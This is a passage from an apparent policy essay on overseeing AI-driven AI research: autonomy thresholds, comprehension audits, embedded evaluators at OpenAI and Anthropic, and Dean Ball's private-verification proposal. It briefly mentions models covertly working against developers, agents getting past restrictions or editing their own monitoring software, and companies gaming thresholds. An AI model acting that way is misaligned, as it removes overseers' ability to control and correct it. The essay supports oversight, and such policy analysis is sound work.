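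Field wants Congress to question chief executives and senior researchers under oath. He also proposes that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) regularly interview researchers anonymously, to learn what they see independently of their employers' public statements. The Institute for Progress, the think tank where Fist and Khan work, recommends giving CAISI at least $84 million a year. Interviews would be especially useful for autonomy, because researchers notice when they have stopped making decisions, even if the permission lists don't show it.

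### Splitting the work

A company could also stay under a threshold by dividing the work. If only "important" changes require an audit, a team could break a new training method into 100 minor edits, none of which looks important by itself.

Bodkin and colleagues have a good answer to this. They define a contribution by its purpose and effect rather than its size, so one contribution may include hundreds of saved changes or agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the result is responsible for all of it. The 100 edits would count as one contribution because they all serve the same new method.

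This works less well when the purpose is vague. "Make training cheaper" could describe one afternoon's work or everything a department does in a year, and the company would prefer whichever definition made the audit easier. Auditors would therefore need the authority to decide which work the purpose covers. They would also need to see work across subsidiaries and contractors, because a company could otherwise divide the work among them.

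### When approval becomes a formality

Several of these thresholds require human approval, but people can easily approve something without understanding it. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who writes, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also cite a randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin on developers learning a new programming library. Those who used AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and they were not significantly faster on average. Bodkin and colleagues found that the amount of code in leading open-source AI projects had risen while reviewers made fewer comments per line. Along with the other evidence, this suggests that reviewers are struggling to keep up, though fewer comments could also mean that the code has improved.

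A comprehension audit would test for this directly. If a share *f* of a company's work would fail and auditors choose *n* pieces at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If 25% of the work would fail an audit, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding a failure. With four people in each 90-minute meeting, that takes about 100 hours of staff time per quarter, plus the auditors' preparation. But if only 5% of the work would fail, 17 audits give a 58% chance, and reaching 99% would take 90 audits. Random audits are good at detecting a general loss of understanding but much less reliable at finding a single badly understood change to a training run. Bodkin and colleagues recommend also auditing work that shows signs of poor review.

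A researcher might also pass by repeating an explanation that an AI had given her. The auditors would ask follow-up questions, look for records showing that she understood the work when she approved it, and give the team too little notice of the meeting to catch up. This should expose someone who has memorised a summary, but not necessarily someone who sincerely believes a wrong explanation, particularly if the auditors used a similar AI to prepare.

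### Thresholds that go out of date

Field's interviewees named milestones that would suggest self-improvement was close, such as top performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems have since passed some of them. The interviewees were split on whether governments should set red lines. Field explains that a precise threshold is easier to enforce but fits an uncertain risk less well. One interviewee, quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the real worry, an intelligence explosion.

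This is a serious problem for any threshold based on a particular test or number. A tenth of research tasks may seem alarming one year and ordinary the next. Thresholds based on a relationship between people and AI, such as whether anyone can explain a change or whether oversight makes research worse, should last longer because they will mean much the same thing with a far more capable model. The numbers would still need regular review, with any changes preferably made by someone other than the company they restrict, since Anthropic changed its research threshold as its models approached it.

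### What small developers would pay

An outside review can cost more than the project it covers. The Darwin Gödel Machine's longest run cost about $22,000. One evaluator's current assessment at OpenAI takes six people four months, or two person-years of work. No university group could pay for that, and a start-up might abandon its research or sell itself to a company with a compliance department.

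The duties at the low steps add little work, since most programmers already keep old versions of their code. A regulator could apply the more demanding duties only to companies above a computing or revenue threshold like California's. This would exempt small teams that cross the high modification step on their own machines. The exemption is probably acceptable for now, but it will matter more as training becomes cheaper.

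Fist and colleagues add two tests for any new rule: it shouldn't systematically disadvantage more cautious companies, and it shouldn't create a system that people could misuse to concentrate power in a few firms. A threshold that relied on honest self-reporting would fail the first test, because a company that admitted crossing it would have to slow down while a less honest one carried on.

### What came of the September pledges

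An independent person inside the company would make many of these problems easier to solve. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model miss what happens during internal use and can't cover the company's controls, on which much of the risk depends.

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to admit such evaluators. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

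The choice of Accenture is harder to defend. Anthropic says evaluators need to be independent, which includes not holding shares in the company they assess. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work and that the two already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they examine. Accenture is large enough not to depend on Anthropic, but it could still lose a valuable partner by publishing a damaging report.

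OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations and includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors can get unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. Their projects are:

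- Apollo Research is checking whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- Goodfire is analysing models while they train.
- METR is assessing alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce is looking for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.

OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI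 replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge. His reading seems fair, because an employee who could talk only to approved colleagues would find it hard to learn that people had stopped reading the code, which is what a comprehension audit must detect.

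The assessments are also short. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit, and Apollo's assessment lasts four months, so an agent could cross a threshold soon after the evaluators left. None of the four announced projects is mainly about how much of OpenAI's research is now led by AI, so any judgment of where the company stands relative to an autonomy threshold would still rest on its own figures.

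Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly describe the conditions and limits of its work. That condition is worth copying into law, because readers will then at least know what the evaluators weren't allowed to check. Courts can go further by ordering a company to hand over documents it would rather keep private. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging about 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, but a lawsuit usually comes after something has gone wrong.

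### Ball's case against technical standards

Dean Ball doubts that officials should write technical thresholds. In February 2026, before he joined OpenAI, he argued in Hyperdimensional that policymakers couldn't yet design good standards for securing, testing or explaining AI built by other AI. He thought trying to do so would probably make safety practices worse. He also expected more advanced AI to change which standards were possible and desirable, so a rule written now might lock in poor methods.

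Ball would instead let companies choose their methods and have private organisations verify that the companies do what they claim. A federal agency would oversee the verifiers, which would publish some findings and give others to the government in confidence. The verifiers would also help turn good practice into technical standards over time, and could report on how automated research affected jobs, competition and national security. Ball prefers private bodies because governments struggle to hire experts and buy technology.

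This wouldn't necessarily need a new law. An insurer could agree to cover some of an AI company's legal liability only if the company passed verification. Ball puts the average cost of a financial audit at under 0.10% of a public company's revenue, though he got the figure from an AI analysis and a quick check of search results. At that rate, a company with $500 million in revenue would pay less than $500,000. Verifying AI research would probably cost more, at least at first, because few people can do it.

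Ball acknowledges that this could fail because the cost might keep new companies out, the industry might capture the verifiers, the verifiers might lobby for rules that discourage competitors, or the process might become a formality. He also disclosed a small stake in an AI insurance start-up and an unpaid advisory role at a verification institute, so he had some interest in the idea.

Ball's argument is convincing for rules that tell a company how to train or secure a model, but weaker for rules about what it must record and when an outsider must look. An official can require a list of what each agent can do, or bar agents from editing their own monitoring software, without knowing the best way to train a model. Choosing the right number is harder. The tenth in the table is a guess, and Ball could reasonably ask why anyone should trust an official's guess more than a company's.

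Verification alone has a different weakness. A company could raise its own threshold, and a week later a verifier could truthfully confirm that the company was below it. A law could address this by specifying what companies must measure, leaving the exact levels to the verifiers, and requiring a public explanation whenever a level changes.

Ball has since moved some way towards supporting legal duties. In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, he supports requiring the largest companies to disclose worrying losses of control, including "warning shots" that cause no material harm. This duty would cover an agent that got past its restrictions but was caught in time, a case that California's current definitions might not cover.
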